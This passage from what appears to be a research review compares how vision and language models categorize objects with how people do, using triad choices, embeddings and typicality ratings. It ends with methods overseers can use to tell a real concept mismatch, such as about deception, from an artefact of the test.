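SigLIP needed little more than new weights for its features, so it must already have had most of the information to form the larger groups. Changing the weights did little for ViT-L, which probably lacked much of that information or held it in a form that a linear transformation couldn't extract. About two-thirds of ViT-L's gain came from a teacher that had never seen the human choices, so most of the improvement isn't evidence that training on people's judgments helps. For DINOv2, the unadjusted teacher made the results worse, and the human judgments account for the whole gain.

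Given one labelled example of each category, the students also classified new images more accurately in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. This is plausible for broad categories, because a network that places lizards near plants will misjudge which other images show animals if its only example is a lizard. All the students improved on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 percentage points. They also improved on tests where the new images came from different subgroups of a category than the training images.

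AligNet's benefits were uneven within narrow categories. It improved agreement with older similarity ratings for animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect this is because THINGS has fewer items from those three categories. DINOv1, the predecessor of DINOv2, scored 63% on fine triads both before and after AligNet. An overseer who needs a model to tell kinds of fruit apart as people do would probably have to collect human judgments about fruit.

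### Dimensions that many networks share

Researchers can also look for human-like dimensions by comparing networks with one another. If networks with different designs and training arrive at the same dimension, it may reflect something about the visual world that people pick up too. Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions and compared the networks with scans of people's brains. They found that reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. The shared dimensions therefore account for most of that similarity, although the similarity itself may not have been high.

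Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested the idea on people's choices as well. They computed similarity matrices for 162 vision models from 22,248 photographs of THINGS objects and split each matrix into 50 non-negative dimensions. For each pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one. The universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average match with its partners in the other models:

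$$u_{m,k}=\frac{1}{161}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\!\left(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\right).$$

Here $w_{m,k}$ lists the scores of all the photographs on dimension $k$ of model $m$, and $\pi(k)$ is the matching dimension in model $m'$. After a correction for chance, a value of 0 means no more agreement than shuffling the photographs would produce, and 1 means that every model has the same dimension. The highest value was 0.54, so no dimension was close to universal.

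Online raters judged 1,059 of the dimensions. They could find no common meaning or look in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% were at least partly about meaning. Architecture, size and ImageNet accuracy did not explain which models had more of the shared dimensions. Training a model with a human-aligned method raised its universality in eight of nine cases.

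The researchers then split each model's dimensions into two halves, one more widely shared across models than the other, and used each half to predict people's triad choices. The more shared half predicted 42% of choices correctly and the less shared half 37%. The difference is reliable but small, and even 42% is closer to guessing (33%) than to the ceiling. Widely shared dimensions are more human-like than idiosyncratic ones, but an overseer who finds the same dimension in many models still has to compare it with people.

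The idiosyncratic dimensions contributed about as much as the shared ones to a model's overall similarity structure. A researcher who describes a model only by the dimensions that people can name may therefore leave out much of what determines its groupings.

### Models that take both images and text

Most of the networks above only process images, but current chat models also take text and can answer a triad question directly. In the Levels test, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) matched the majority on coarse triads about as often as an individual person did. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 55%.

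Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including 23 closed ones such as Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the closed models matched people's choices on THINGS triads better than any of the 15 image networks in the study. None of the seven open models, all fairly small, beat a simple guessing strategy.

Small open models may score badly partly because they answer without reasoning first. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* tested three sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL. The models agreed with people on 37% to 41% of THINGS triads when they had to answer immediately, and on 52% to 55% when they reasoned first. The largest model had the lowest score without reasoning and the highest with it. Fine-tuning on explanations based on human dimensions then raised all three to between 56% and 57%. Reasoning made a larger difference than fine-tuning,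 and a low score from immediate answers is weak evidence that a model's concepts differ from people's.

In the same work, agreement fell from 53% to 49% when the smallest model was told which human dimension mattered most in each triad. The model may apply a named feature differently from people, just as VGG-16's animal dimension differed from theirs. A small model may also reason worse under a restrictive instruction.

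A model's agreement with people on one task is a poor guide to its agreement on another. Athreya and Malladi also asked models which of three coloured marks was the odd one out, how many colours a chart contained, and what object a silhouette showed. The models' rankings on different tasks correlated at 0.15 to 0.62.

On the silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people. To see whether models and people found the same silhouettes difficult, the researchers measured error consistency:

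$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen by chance. If each is right 80% of the time, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of items by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the observed figure is 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Only four of the 34 models matched people's error pattern as well as people match one another's, and all four were closed models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The most accurate model can therefore also make the most humanlike errors, but most of the accurate models made different mistakes from people.

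Results with images may not carry over to text, either. *Aligned Machine* (2026) compared people's similarity judgments with those of embedding models that handle both images and text. The models agreed with people on 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons between images. They agreed less often when the comparison involved text, and every model agreed least often when both items were text.

### Which kinds of mismatch do the images support?

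The best-supported difference between vision models and people is in how much weight they give each feature. Changing only the weights of SigLIP's features raised its agreement with people on coarse triads from 47% to 68%, so a good part of the disagreement had been about weighting. The evidence is thinner for current closed models because Athreya and Malladi measured how often the models agree with people, not which features they use. Results from VGG-16 show that the rate of agreement does not always indicate whether a model uses the same features as people.

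There is also good evidence that ImageNet classifiers group images more finely than people do. They separate narrow categories well but fail to combine them into larger ones. This seems to result from their training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's coarse score suggests that it needn't persist in newer models.

Whether models and people draw different boundaries depends on the category. Most of the models in the Levels test did about as well as people at the boundaries between ImageNet categories. But a category that a researcher infers from a network's dimensions, such as "animal", can include cages and leave out some animals.

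None of these studies asked people how typical each image was of its category, so they provide little evidence about typicality. If a network gives a real animal a low score on the animal dimension, that could mean either that the network treats it as an atypical animal or that it doesn't treat it as an animal at all.

People's groupings shift with context. A fixed embedding gives an aeroplane and a bird the same similarity whatever else is in view, whereas a person may find them more alike after seeing a kite than after seeing a lorry. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) added a context image to each triad and let it change the similarities among the other three images. This predicted people's choices better, even for networks that earlier training had already brought closer to human judgments. Some of the disagreement in the other studies may therefore come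 from comparing fixed similarities with human judgments that vary with context.

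## Do language models draw the same categories as people?

Researchers can ask a language model for its judgments or read its embeddings, and the two methods can give different results for the same model. This explains part of the conflict between papers that find human-like concepts in language models and papers that find human meaning missing.

### Millions of odd-one-out choices

Du and colleagues relied mostly on asking models to make choices. They collected 4.7 million choices each from GPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model, then fitted embeddings with 66 dimensions to them. Gemini received photographs, as people had, while GPT-3.5 received only names and short descriptions. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

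The models' broad categories matched people's well. The researchers took 1,112 objects from 18 categories and assigned each object to the category whose average position was nearest. This gave the right category for 83% of objects in GPT-3.5's embedding, 78% in Gemini's and 87% in the human embedding, compared with about 10% by chance.

The dimensions matched less well. Each model's embedding had 66 dimensions, of which 31 for GPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology, but only people had dimensions for "red", "white" and "black". The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock, which people seem to fold into broader ones such as food. Language models also made some groups too narrow when sorting cards.

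These differences can change a choice. Given a fire extinguisher, a tomato and a helmet, a person might pick the helmet as the odd one out because the other two are red, while a model might pick the tomato because the other two protect people. People's choices also seem to draw on more features. Keeping 95% to 99% of an embedding's power to predict choices took 7 to 13 dimensions per object for people, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

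In *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, McKnight and Fyshe (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the names of objects from the THINGS database. Over half of the model's labelled dimensions had a correlation above 0.5 with a human dimension that had a similar label. The human dimensions it captured worst included "red" and "colorful". McKnight and Fyshe suspect this is because the model wasn't shown photographs. A written description of a fire extinguisher, for example, needn't mention that it is red.

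But Gemini was given the photographs, and it also lacked dimensions for red and black, although it had some for shape. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a related gap in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using human ratings of about 4,442 words instead of pictures. Access to the photographs therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, at least for models of that generation.

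McKnight and Fyshe also tested whether GPT-3.5 could replace some of the human participants. They kept between an eighth and seven-eighths of 1.46 million human answers and replaced the rest with the model's. In every case, the mixed data gave an embedding less like people's than the remaining human answers did alone. An overseer who is short of human judgments would therefore do better with a small human sample than with one supplemented with answers from a model like this.

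Du and colleagues also compared the embeddings with brain scans of people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of scenes. They estimated where each photograph would lie in each embedding, then checked whether photographs close together also produced similar brain activity. Across the brain, GPT-3.5's embedding did about 60% as well as the human one, and Gemini's about 85%. The match was closest in regions that respond to bodies, places or faces. An embedding may do well there largely by separating people, animals and places, so the scans add little evidence that the finer categories agree.

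### Which models agree most with people?

Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open models on 128 THINGS objects. The models' agreement with the human embedding, measured by Procrustes R², ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J, an early open model, to 0.49 for Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct.

The strongest predictor of agreement with people was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests instead of just continuing a text. Models with wider layers, or with room for longer inputs, also agreed more. So did larger models and those with more training data, but neither size nor data predicted agreement once the analysis controlled for the other features. Training on images as well as text did not help, although the sample had few such models. These results are correlational, because the researchers did not train models that differed in only one respect.

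Instruction tuning could raise the score without changing a model's concepts. A model that has learned only to continue text may answer a question badly even if its embedding places the items much as people would. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, provide a way to check. They tested 32 small and mid-sized models on 2,539 word triads that people had already judged. As well as asking the instruction-tuned models, they read every model's internal activity and took the word closer to the reference word as its choice. Three of their models also appear in Studdiford and colleagues' ranking, both with and without instruction tuning:

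| Model | Answers (Procrustes R²), before and after tuning | Internal activity (match with majority), before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.13 → 0.32 | 77% → 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 → 0.44 | 77% → 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10 → 0.46 | 66% → 79% |

Random guessing would match the majority half the time, and an individual person matched it 82% of the time on average. The internal activity of the Gemma models already matched it at close to that rate before tuning, so most of the improvement in their answers probably came from learning to answer questions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, tuning also brought the internal activity much closer to people's judgments.

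Later training doesn't always bring a model closer to people. In the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, Procrustes R² rose from 0.30 to 0.39 after training on example answers. Further training on preferred answers, and then on tasks with checkable solutions, raised it only to 0.41. In the 7-billion-parameter version, training on tasks with checkable solutions cut it from 0.36 to 0.24.

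A small model's internal activity can match people's judgments much better than its answers do. In the word-triad study, the internal activity of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B matched the majority on 80% of triads, but its answers matched on only 48%, no better than guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, both figures were 82%. Linhardt and colleagues read each model at whichever layer matched people best, which raises the internal figure a little, but hardly by 30 percentage points. An overseer who uses a very small model as a cheap labeller may therefore get random labels even though the model represents the distinction internally.

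Some disagreements persisted in every model. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow". The internal activity of every model without instruction tuning favoured "rat". The question doesn't specify a kind of similarity, so it is reasonable to go by what cats do, as most people did, or to place one small mammal near another, as these models did.

Studdiford and colleagues also found that models agreed with people more about furniture and containers than about animals and food. Group size could explain some of this difference, because Procrustes analysis can align a few points more easily than many, and the set has 20 animals but fewer pieces of furniture. Agreement was also higher for concrete objects and typical members of a category, and lower for words with several meanings.

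The researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". Instruction tuning again predicted more agreement with people, as did wider layers and longer inputs. The replication compares models with one another, so it does not establish that they understand emotion words as well as object words.

Among the open models, those with better benchmark scores generally agreed more with people. Agreement correlated most strongly (0.74) with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9 on that benchmark, agreed with people less than some open models with much lower scores. FastText, a far smaller system that gives each word one fixed position, also agreed well with people. Overseers therefore can't assume that a capable model groups things as they do. The result doesn't establish that stronger models are moving away from human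 categories, because GPT-5.4 is only one model and the prompt asked for just the name of an object.

### Clusters without typicality

Shani and colleagues used only embeddings, so their method doesn't work on closed models such as Claude, whose embeddings aren't public. They used k-means to divide their 1,049 items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored how well the clusters matched the categories by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical groups.

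The average AMI was about 0.45 at the input, where each word has a fixed position, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat some models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate modern language models, scored nearly as high. Models also form broad categories early in training. An earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters reached 80% of its final agreement in the first tenth of its training.

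The researchers measured how close each item lay to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. At the input, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The correlations were even lower in the layers that separated the categories best.

The paper explains this pattern by compression. In its account, models favour compact categories, while people keep categories that are statistically wasteful but rich in meaning. The evidence is a score in which lower is better:

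$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the complexity of a grouping, or how many bits of information an item's group provides about which item it is:

$$I(X;C)=\log_2|X|-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |c|\log_2|c| .$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of items and $|c|$ is the number in group $c$. The first term is zero bits when all the items are in one group. The second term, distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's position $e_i$ and the centre of its group $\bar e_c$. It is zero when every item has its own group. The weight $\beta$, which the researchers set to 1, determines how much distortion counts.

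Take eight animals that a model's embedding places on a line. A robin, a sparrow and an eagle are at 0, a penguin is at 3, and four kinds of fish are at 4. People make a group of birds and a group of fish. K-means, which looks for tight groups, puts the penguin with the fish:

| | Complexity | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's groups | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.84 |
| K-means groups | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 |

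By this measure, the grouping that puts a penguin with the fish is more efficient. In the study, the clusters from every model scored lower, meaning more efficient, than the human categories. But k-means groups items to reduce distortion in the embedding, and people did not form their categories that way, so the human categories were almost certain to score worse. The score is therefore poor evidence that models have compressed their concepts more than people have. The clustering and typicality results don't depend on this score.

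### Asking for typicality directly

Researchers can measure typicality from a model's responses to text as well as from the distance between "robin" and "bird" in an embedding. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested how readily models accepted sentences such as "a robin is a bird", and whether they would extend a made-up ability from robins to all birds. According to *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, the first test gave correlations with human ratings of 0.24 to 0.41. This was a modest improvement on word2vec, which averaged 0.29 across 16 categories in an earlier study cited in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024).

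Later chat models could give ratings directly. Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, asked GPT-3.5 to rate how typical items were of their categories, then compared its ratings with people's ratings from earlier studies in Dutch and English. On the Dutch set, which covered 15 categories, GPT-3.5's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with people's. The best embedding-based prediction of the same ratings had reached 0.37. On the English set, GPT-3.5 reached 0.64 with younger adults and 0.60 with older ones.

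The correlations behind these averages varied widely by category. For the Dutch ratings, the correlation was 0.92 for musical instruments and 0.85 for fruit, but only 0.19 for birds, where the embedding-based prediction did better (0.43). The researchers also compared GPT-3.5 with each of the 28 people who had rated each category. Its ratings were closer to the group's average than any person's on musical instruments, and further from it than everyone's on birds. Overall, they were slightly further from the average than a typical person's.

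Gupta, Haarer and colleagues, in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o-mini in five languages and eight categories. They took human typicality from studies in which people listed members of a category, and averaged ten ratings from the model for each item. The average correlations were:

| Language | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
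| French | 0.74 |
| English | 0.69 |
| German | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | 0.17 |

The Portuguese lists came from children aged 3 to 12, and the German study had only 20 participants, so the lower scores may partly reflect the human data. The amount of training text doesn't explain the ranking well, since French probably makes up only about 3% of the model's training data and English about 28%. The model was prompted to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country, so the scores measure how well it predicts people's judgments, as the simulated card sorts did.

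Models can also judge how typical a whole text is of a category. Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate how typical books were of literary genres and how typical tweets were of the two main US parties. Its ratings matched human judgments at least as well as those from earlier methods that needed extensive training on such texts.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models lack typicality, but they don't contradict Shani and colleagues' measurements. The studies used different models and different human ratings, so some of the improvement may come from better models rather than from asking them questions. A better test would both question a model and measure its internal activity, as Du and colleagues did for similarity in their triad work. Qwen2-VL's answers correlated with people's similarity judgments at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for its internal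 activity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. Among the smallest models in the word-triad study, questioning did worse than measuring internal activity.

A model's answers matter more than its embeddings to someone who instructs it in words. But a search tool that ranks documents by their distance from a query depends on the embeddings, so their weak typicality could matter there. A search for "bird" might rank documents about bats above documents about robins, even if a chat model built on similar technology would rate robins as better examples of birds.

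*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) offers newer but less direct evidence. It had models rate how common a feature is in a category and how strongly the feature points to that category, for example how likely a lion is to have a mane and how likely an animal with a mane is to be a lion. Individual models' correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 for the first kind of question and from 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. Averaging several models' ratings usually did at least as well as the best single model. An overseer could use such an average to predict human ratings, but it would hide a mismatch in the particular model the overseer uses.

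Ratings also can't reveal category members that only the model would include, because the researcher supplies the items. A model could rate every real fir much as a botanist would and still include firs that don't exist. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* had models list kinds of 187 everyday things in Italian. Even for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, only 82% of the expressions it produced occurred in a large collection of Italian web pages. It had apparently used real names as templates, turning a "five-armed candelabrum" into one with thirteen arms and inventing a "white Scotch fir".

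### Cases that divide people

If a model and its overseers share a concept, the same cases should be difficult for both. An olive, for example, is a fruit to a botanist but not to most cooks, so a model that has learned how people use the word should be less certain about olives than about apples. Little direct evidence exists on how current models handle such everyday cases, and most of it comes from studies in which people and models classify texts.

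*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with people much less on texts that people disagreed about. Some of this is inevitable, because a model can't agree with two people who give different answers. But the models also disagreed more with one another on these texts, so the cause is probably ambiguity in the text or the instructions more than a peculiarity of any one model.

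However, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that a model can match people's usual labels without matching how divided people are. Correlations with people differed widely between emotions, at 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. Agreement tended to be higher for emotions that people express with telltale words, such as "thanks" for gratitude. The word-triad study found a similar weakness inside the models. How clearly a model's internal activity favoured one word over the other correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how far people agreed, and larger models did no better. An overseer shouldn't take a model's confidence as an estimate of how many people would agree with it.

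Models can also draw a category's boundary in a different place than people do. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) studied models that helped researchers decide which papers belonged in a literature review. One model excluded a paper because it did not classify Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry, whereas the researcher counted any company that develops software. Models often read terms too narrowly in this way, but one accepted a formula for estimating the size of software as a form of expert judgment when the human reviewers did not.

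Like the model, most people would probably not count Volvo Trucks as part of the "software industry". The researcher was using the term in an unusually broad sense, so a model that drew the category exactly as the general public does would still have excluded the paper.

### Why the headlines conflict

Du and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts emerge in language models, but Shani and colleagues conclude that models lose the nuances of human meaning. They disagree partly about what counts as a good match. Du and colleagues call a correlation above 0.4 between two dimensions strong, while Shani and colleagues call BERT's correlation of 0.38 with human typicality modest. The two correlations measure different things, but in either case a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation. Du and colleagues also report that people and both models share 38 of the 66 dimensions,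 but their threshold for a shared dimension is a correlation of only 0.2, which accounts for 4% of the variation.

The studies also test different distinctions. Three objects drawn at random from THINGS are seldom of the same kind, so most of Du and colleagues' questions test broad groupings, while typicality concerns differences within a group. Shani and colleagues tested both on the same embeddings and found moderate agreement with people on the groups but little on typicality. A paper that reported only one of these results could therefore suggest that models categorize as people do or that they don't, depending on which result it reported.

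Agreement on broad groups is enough for some jobs, such as separating a museum's records of animals from its records of tools. But a publisher who asks a model for six typical birds to illustrate a children's dictionary needs it to rank birds by typicality as people do, and GPT-3.5's ratings differed most from people's for birds.

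## How can a real mismatch be told from an artefact of the test?

GPT-3.5 rated the typicality of birds differently from people, possibly because it had a different concept of a bird. But it may also have used the rating scale oddly, or another wording might have changed its answers. It may have been predicting what people would say, or the people may have disagreed among themselves. An overseer can test these other explanations before calling the difference a concept mismatch.

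### Does the difference survive a change of task?

If two tasks measure the same concepts, they should give roughly the same picture of them. Cross-task coherence is how far one participant's concepts look the same when a researcher elicits them by different tasks. Suresh and colleagues measured it in 2023 for people and for GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models. They used the names of 15 tools and 15 reptiles (counting a toad and a salamander as reptiles) in three tasks:

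- **Features.** Belgian students listed features of each item in Dutch, and four raters judged which features applied to which items.
- **Triads.** Eighteen online workers in the United States chose which of two items was more like a third.
- **Ratings.** Ten online workers rated the similarity of all 435 pairs on a seven-point scale.

GPT-3 did the same tasks. The researchers turned each set of answers into an embedding with three dimensions and computed how much of the variation in one embedding another explained:

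| Embeddings compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triads | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Triads and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

The paper suggests that GPT-3 may have no stable conceptual core and that each task produces its own structure. But the low figures come mainly from GPT-3's ratings, which explained only 14% of the variation in people's triad embedding, while its triads explained 80%. A model that handles a seven-point scale badly would produce this pattern whatever its concepts.

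Comparing GPT-3's results across tasks is more useful to an overseer. Its triad results explained 82% of the variation in people's feature embedding, but only 72% of the variation in its own. An overseer who had only the triad results from GPT-3 might have taken the unexplained 18% for a concept mismatch, even though those results left 28% of the variation in GPT-3's own embedding unexplained. A difference from people is evidence of a mismatch only if the model's results on different tasks agree with each other better than they agree with people's.

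The human figures probably overstate people's coherence somewhat. Each human embedding pools many people's answers, which evens out individual quirks, and nobody did all three tasks. The choice of items also raises the figures. If the gap between tools and reptiles accounts for 90% of the variation in each of two embeddings, the embeddings will share about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) even when their arrangements within each group are unrelated. In people's triads and ratings, the items within each group did lie close together. A stricter test would compute coherence separately for the tools and the reptiles.

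Small changes within a task can matter too. GPT-3 produced 786 item-feature pairs when it listed features freely, but it affirmed 7,845, about ten times as many, when the researchers asked yes or no about all 17,400 possible pairs. The embedding from the yes-or-no answers, which is the one in the table, matched people's better than the embedding from the free lists.

GPT-3 is old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the three-task test on current models. Suresh and colleagues found that reasoning before answering made some models more coherent, though still much less coherent than people. Studdiford and colleagues report that both forms of triad question give comparable structures, but the two forms are almost the same task. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used one kind of internal representation from Llama 3 70B to predict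 people's similarity judgments, categories and ratings of particular features. Llama's representations followed human categories more clearly than older word embeddings did. So a newer model may have one internal structure that could serve several tasks, but this doesn't establish that its answers always draw on that structure. Current models are probably more coherent than GPT-3 was, and an overseer can check a particular model by giving it two tasks with the same items.

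### Consistent answers can depend on the wrong thing

A model that gives the same answers every time might still be answering a different question from the one the researcher intended. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, shows this with a guessing game. The model is given two lists of ten objects and the hidden pair, for example a grapefruit and a faucet. It must send one of six descriptions of size to help someone else find the pair.

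There are two sensible strategies: choose the clue that fits the pair best, or choose one that rules out more of the other pairs. "About the size of a football" fits this pair best, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the study. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits the pair a little worse but rules out more of the other pairs, because it applies to only 231 objects. Because the game has only 100 possible pairs, Huynh could calculate exactly how each strategy and random choice would score.

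The study tested seven small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and read their choices from their probabilities by three different rules. That makes 21 combinations of model and rule. For each one, Huynh measured whether the choices depended on the hidden pair:

$$\text{excess}=P(\text{same choice in both orders})-\sum_o p_o^2 .$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of all choices that go to option $o$, and the two orders are shuffled versions of the same question. The subtraction is necessary because a model that sends the same description 93% of the time will give matching answers in the two orders about 87% of the time, even if its choices don't depend on the objects. The excess was positive in all 21 combinations, so every model's choices depended on the objects.

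The next measure was how informative the chosen descriptions were. Random choice scores 0.459 on this scale, the best-fitting description 0.691 and the most informative one 1. The 21 combinations scored between 0.463 and 0.670, and 8 were statistically indistinguishable from random choice. In 5 combinations, the descriptions fitted the hidden pair worse than random ones would. The larger version of Qwen3 without instruction tuning had one of the highest excess scores (0.216) under one rule, but its choices were only 0.022 more informative than random ones. Across the 21 combinations, excess score and informativeness correlated at 0.30.

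The models were responding to something about the objects, but Huynh could not establish what. The evidence is also narrow, because the models' choices reliably depended on the objects in only one of the four kinds of question, those about size, and there are no human results yet. People might also score close to random on the harder items. Even so, the study is a clear example of models answering consistently without the ability that the test was supposed to measure.

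The same thing could happen in a card sort. Suppose a model sorts 20 statements identically in ten shuffled runs, but calls a statement "deceptive" whenever it contains "all", "every" or "never". An overseer who checked only for consistency might report that the model has an unusual concept of deception. To catch this, the overseer should work out beforehand how several rules would sort the cards, including simple ones based on a keyword or the length of the statement, and how well random sorting would do. The cards need to include statements that these rules would sort differently.

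### Order, wording and layout

Huynh also tried the game with lettered options. The models' choices did not depend on the objects in any of 32 tests, and in 11 the model picked the same letter every time. Writing "(A)" instead of "A" changed about a third of the choices. In the version without letters, adding one sentence telling the model that the other person would consider every possible pair changed about one choice in six. For the largest model, it changed 38%. Different rules for reading a choice from the probabilities gave the same choice only about 60% of the time.

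Larger models are probably steadier than these small ones, but reversing the options or adding a negation could also overturn the verdicts of the larger models tested on the insurance disputes described earlier. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that GPT-4 learned rules from examples better than an earlier study had reported. The newer prompt arranged the examples differently and left out the earlier study's samples of possible concepts, and OpenAI may have updated the model between the two studies, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Researchers should therefore record the version and date of the model and change one thing at a time.

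Some changes of wording alter the question. As with "cat", "rat" and "meow", people tended to match "dryer" with "lint", while language models tended to match it with "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest, from only a handful of examples, that people sometimes judge similarity by association and models more often by type. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish answers that may vary because the item is ambiguous from those that may vary because participants understand the task differently. The dryer example looks like the second kind.

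An overseer can check by asking people and the model two narrower questions: which of these is the same kind of thing as a dryer, and which would you find with one? If they agree on both, they differed only in how they read "similar". If they also disagree on these questions, the difference is more likely to be in their concepts.

A practical test is to run every item in three orders and three wordings, each time in a fresh session. If the model's answers vary as much between wordings as they differ from the overseers' answers, the overseers have not found a mismatch. Some of the overseers should get the different wordings too, because wording may also affect their answers.

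### Whose categories is the model reporting?

As with the simulated card sorts, a model may predict people's answers instead of revealing the categories it uses in its own work. Ying and colleagues also warn that the training data probably include well-known psychological tests and their expected answers. New items reduce the risk that the model was trained on the test. A model may also fit its answers to the tester's apparent preferences. A hint about the user's opinion can change some answers, so the question shouldn't reveal which answer the overseers prefer.

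A useful design comes from Marti and colleagues, whose participants guessed after each choice how many people out of 100 would agree. An overseer can ask a model whether "Every test I ran passed" is deceptive, then ask in a separate session how many of 100 overseers would call it deceptive. If the two answers differ, the model can at least distinguish its own classification from other people's. If they match, the model may share the overseers' concept or may be predicting their answer both times, and the overseer has to look at its behaviour to tell which.

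For the concept of deception, a suitable task is to screen another assistant's reports. The overseer gives the model ordinary work logs and asks it to flag deceptive reports, without mentioning a study of concepts. Some of the logs contain true but misleading statements, and the overseer counts how many of these the model flags.

If the model's internal activity is available, a researcher can also train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a distinction from that activity. The result may differ from the model's own answers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether four small language models could recognise which capabilities a task requires. Probes identified the requirements correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of tasks, but the models' answers were correct for only 54% to 69%, even after four examples. This gap overstates how much the internal activity added, because classifiers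 that used only the text of the task were right 83% to 86% of the time. When the tasks were deceptively worded, accuracy fell to between 58% and 62% for the probes and between 36% and 39% for the text classifiers. The internal activity therefore contained information beyond the surface wording, and this information was often missing from the models' answers.

The three kinds of evidence can disagree. Suppose that overseers treat true but misleading statements as deceptive, and want to know whether a model does:

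| Calls them deceptive when asked | Flags them when screening | Probe separates them from honest statements | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | It can draw the distinction but doesn't apply it in its work |
| Yes | No | No | It may be repeating how people use the word |
| No | Yes | Yes | The wording or format of the question distorted its answers |
| No | No | Yes | It notices the difference but doesn't count it as deception |
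| No | No | No | It may lack the distinction altogether |

A card sort alone would miss a mismatch in a model that answers like the overseers but screens differently. It would also wrongly flag a model that misread the question but screens as the overseers want.

Neither behaviour nor a probe alone can show that a mismatch is real. A model might fail to flag a misleading report because it missed one line in a long log, or because its instructions discouraged false alarms. To separate these causes, the overseer can include outright lies that are equally hard to spot. If the model flags the lies but not the misleading truths, a missed line is a poor explanation. A probe detects information in the model whether or not the model uses it.

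The cases also have to be varied enough to separate similar concepts. Two concepts can classify every case in a sample the same way and still differ on other cases, as "knowingly false" and "meant to mislead" do when the sample contains only outright lies and honest reports. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), an experiment on concepts that models infer from examples, scores each stated concept on how accurately it classifies new cases and, more strictly, on whether it matches the intended concept over all possible inputs.

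### What counts as a fair comparison?

Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, but poor control of their hands hides this knowledge when they drop their toys. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses this example to separate competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

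Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer, each with a case from computer vision:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a network call a cat a dog. When researchers required the changes to work on networks that saw through a simulated retina, the altered cats looked doglike to people too.
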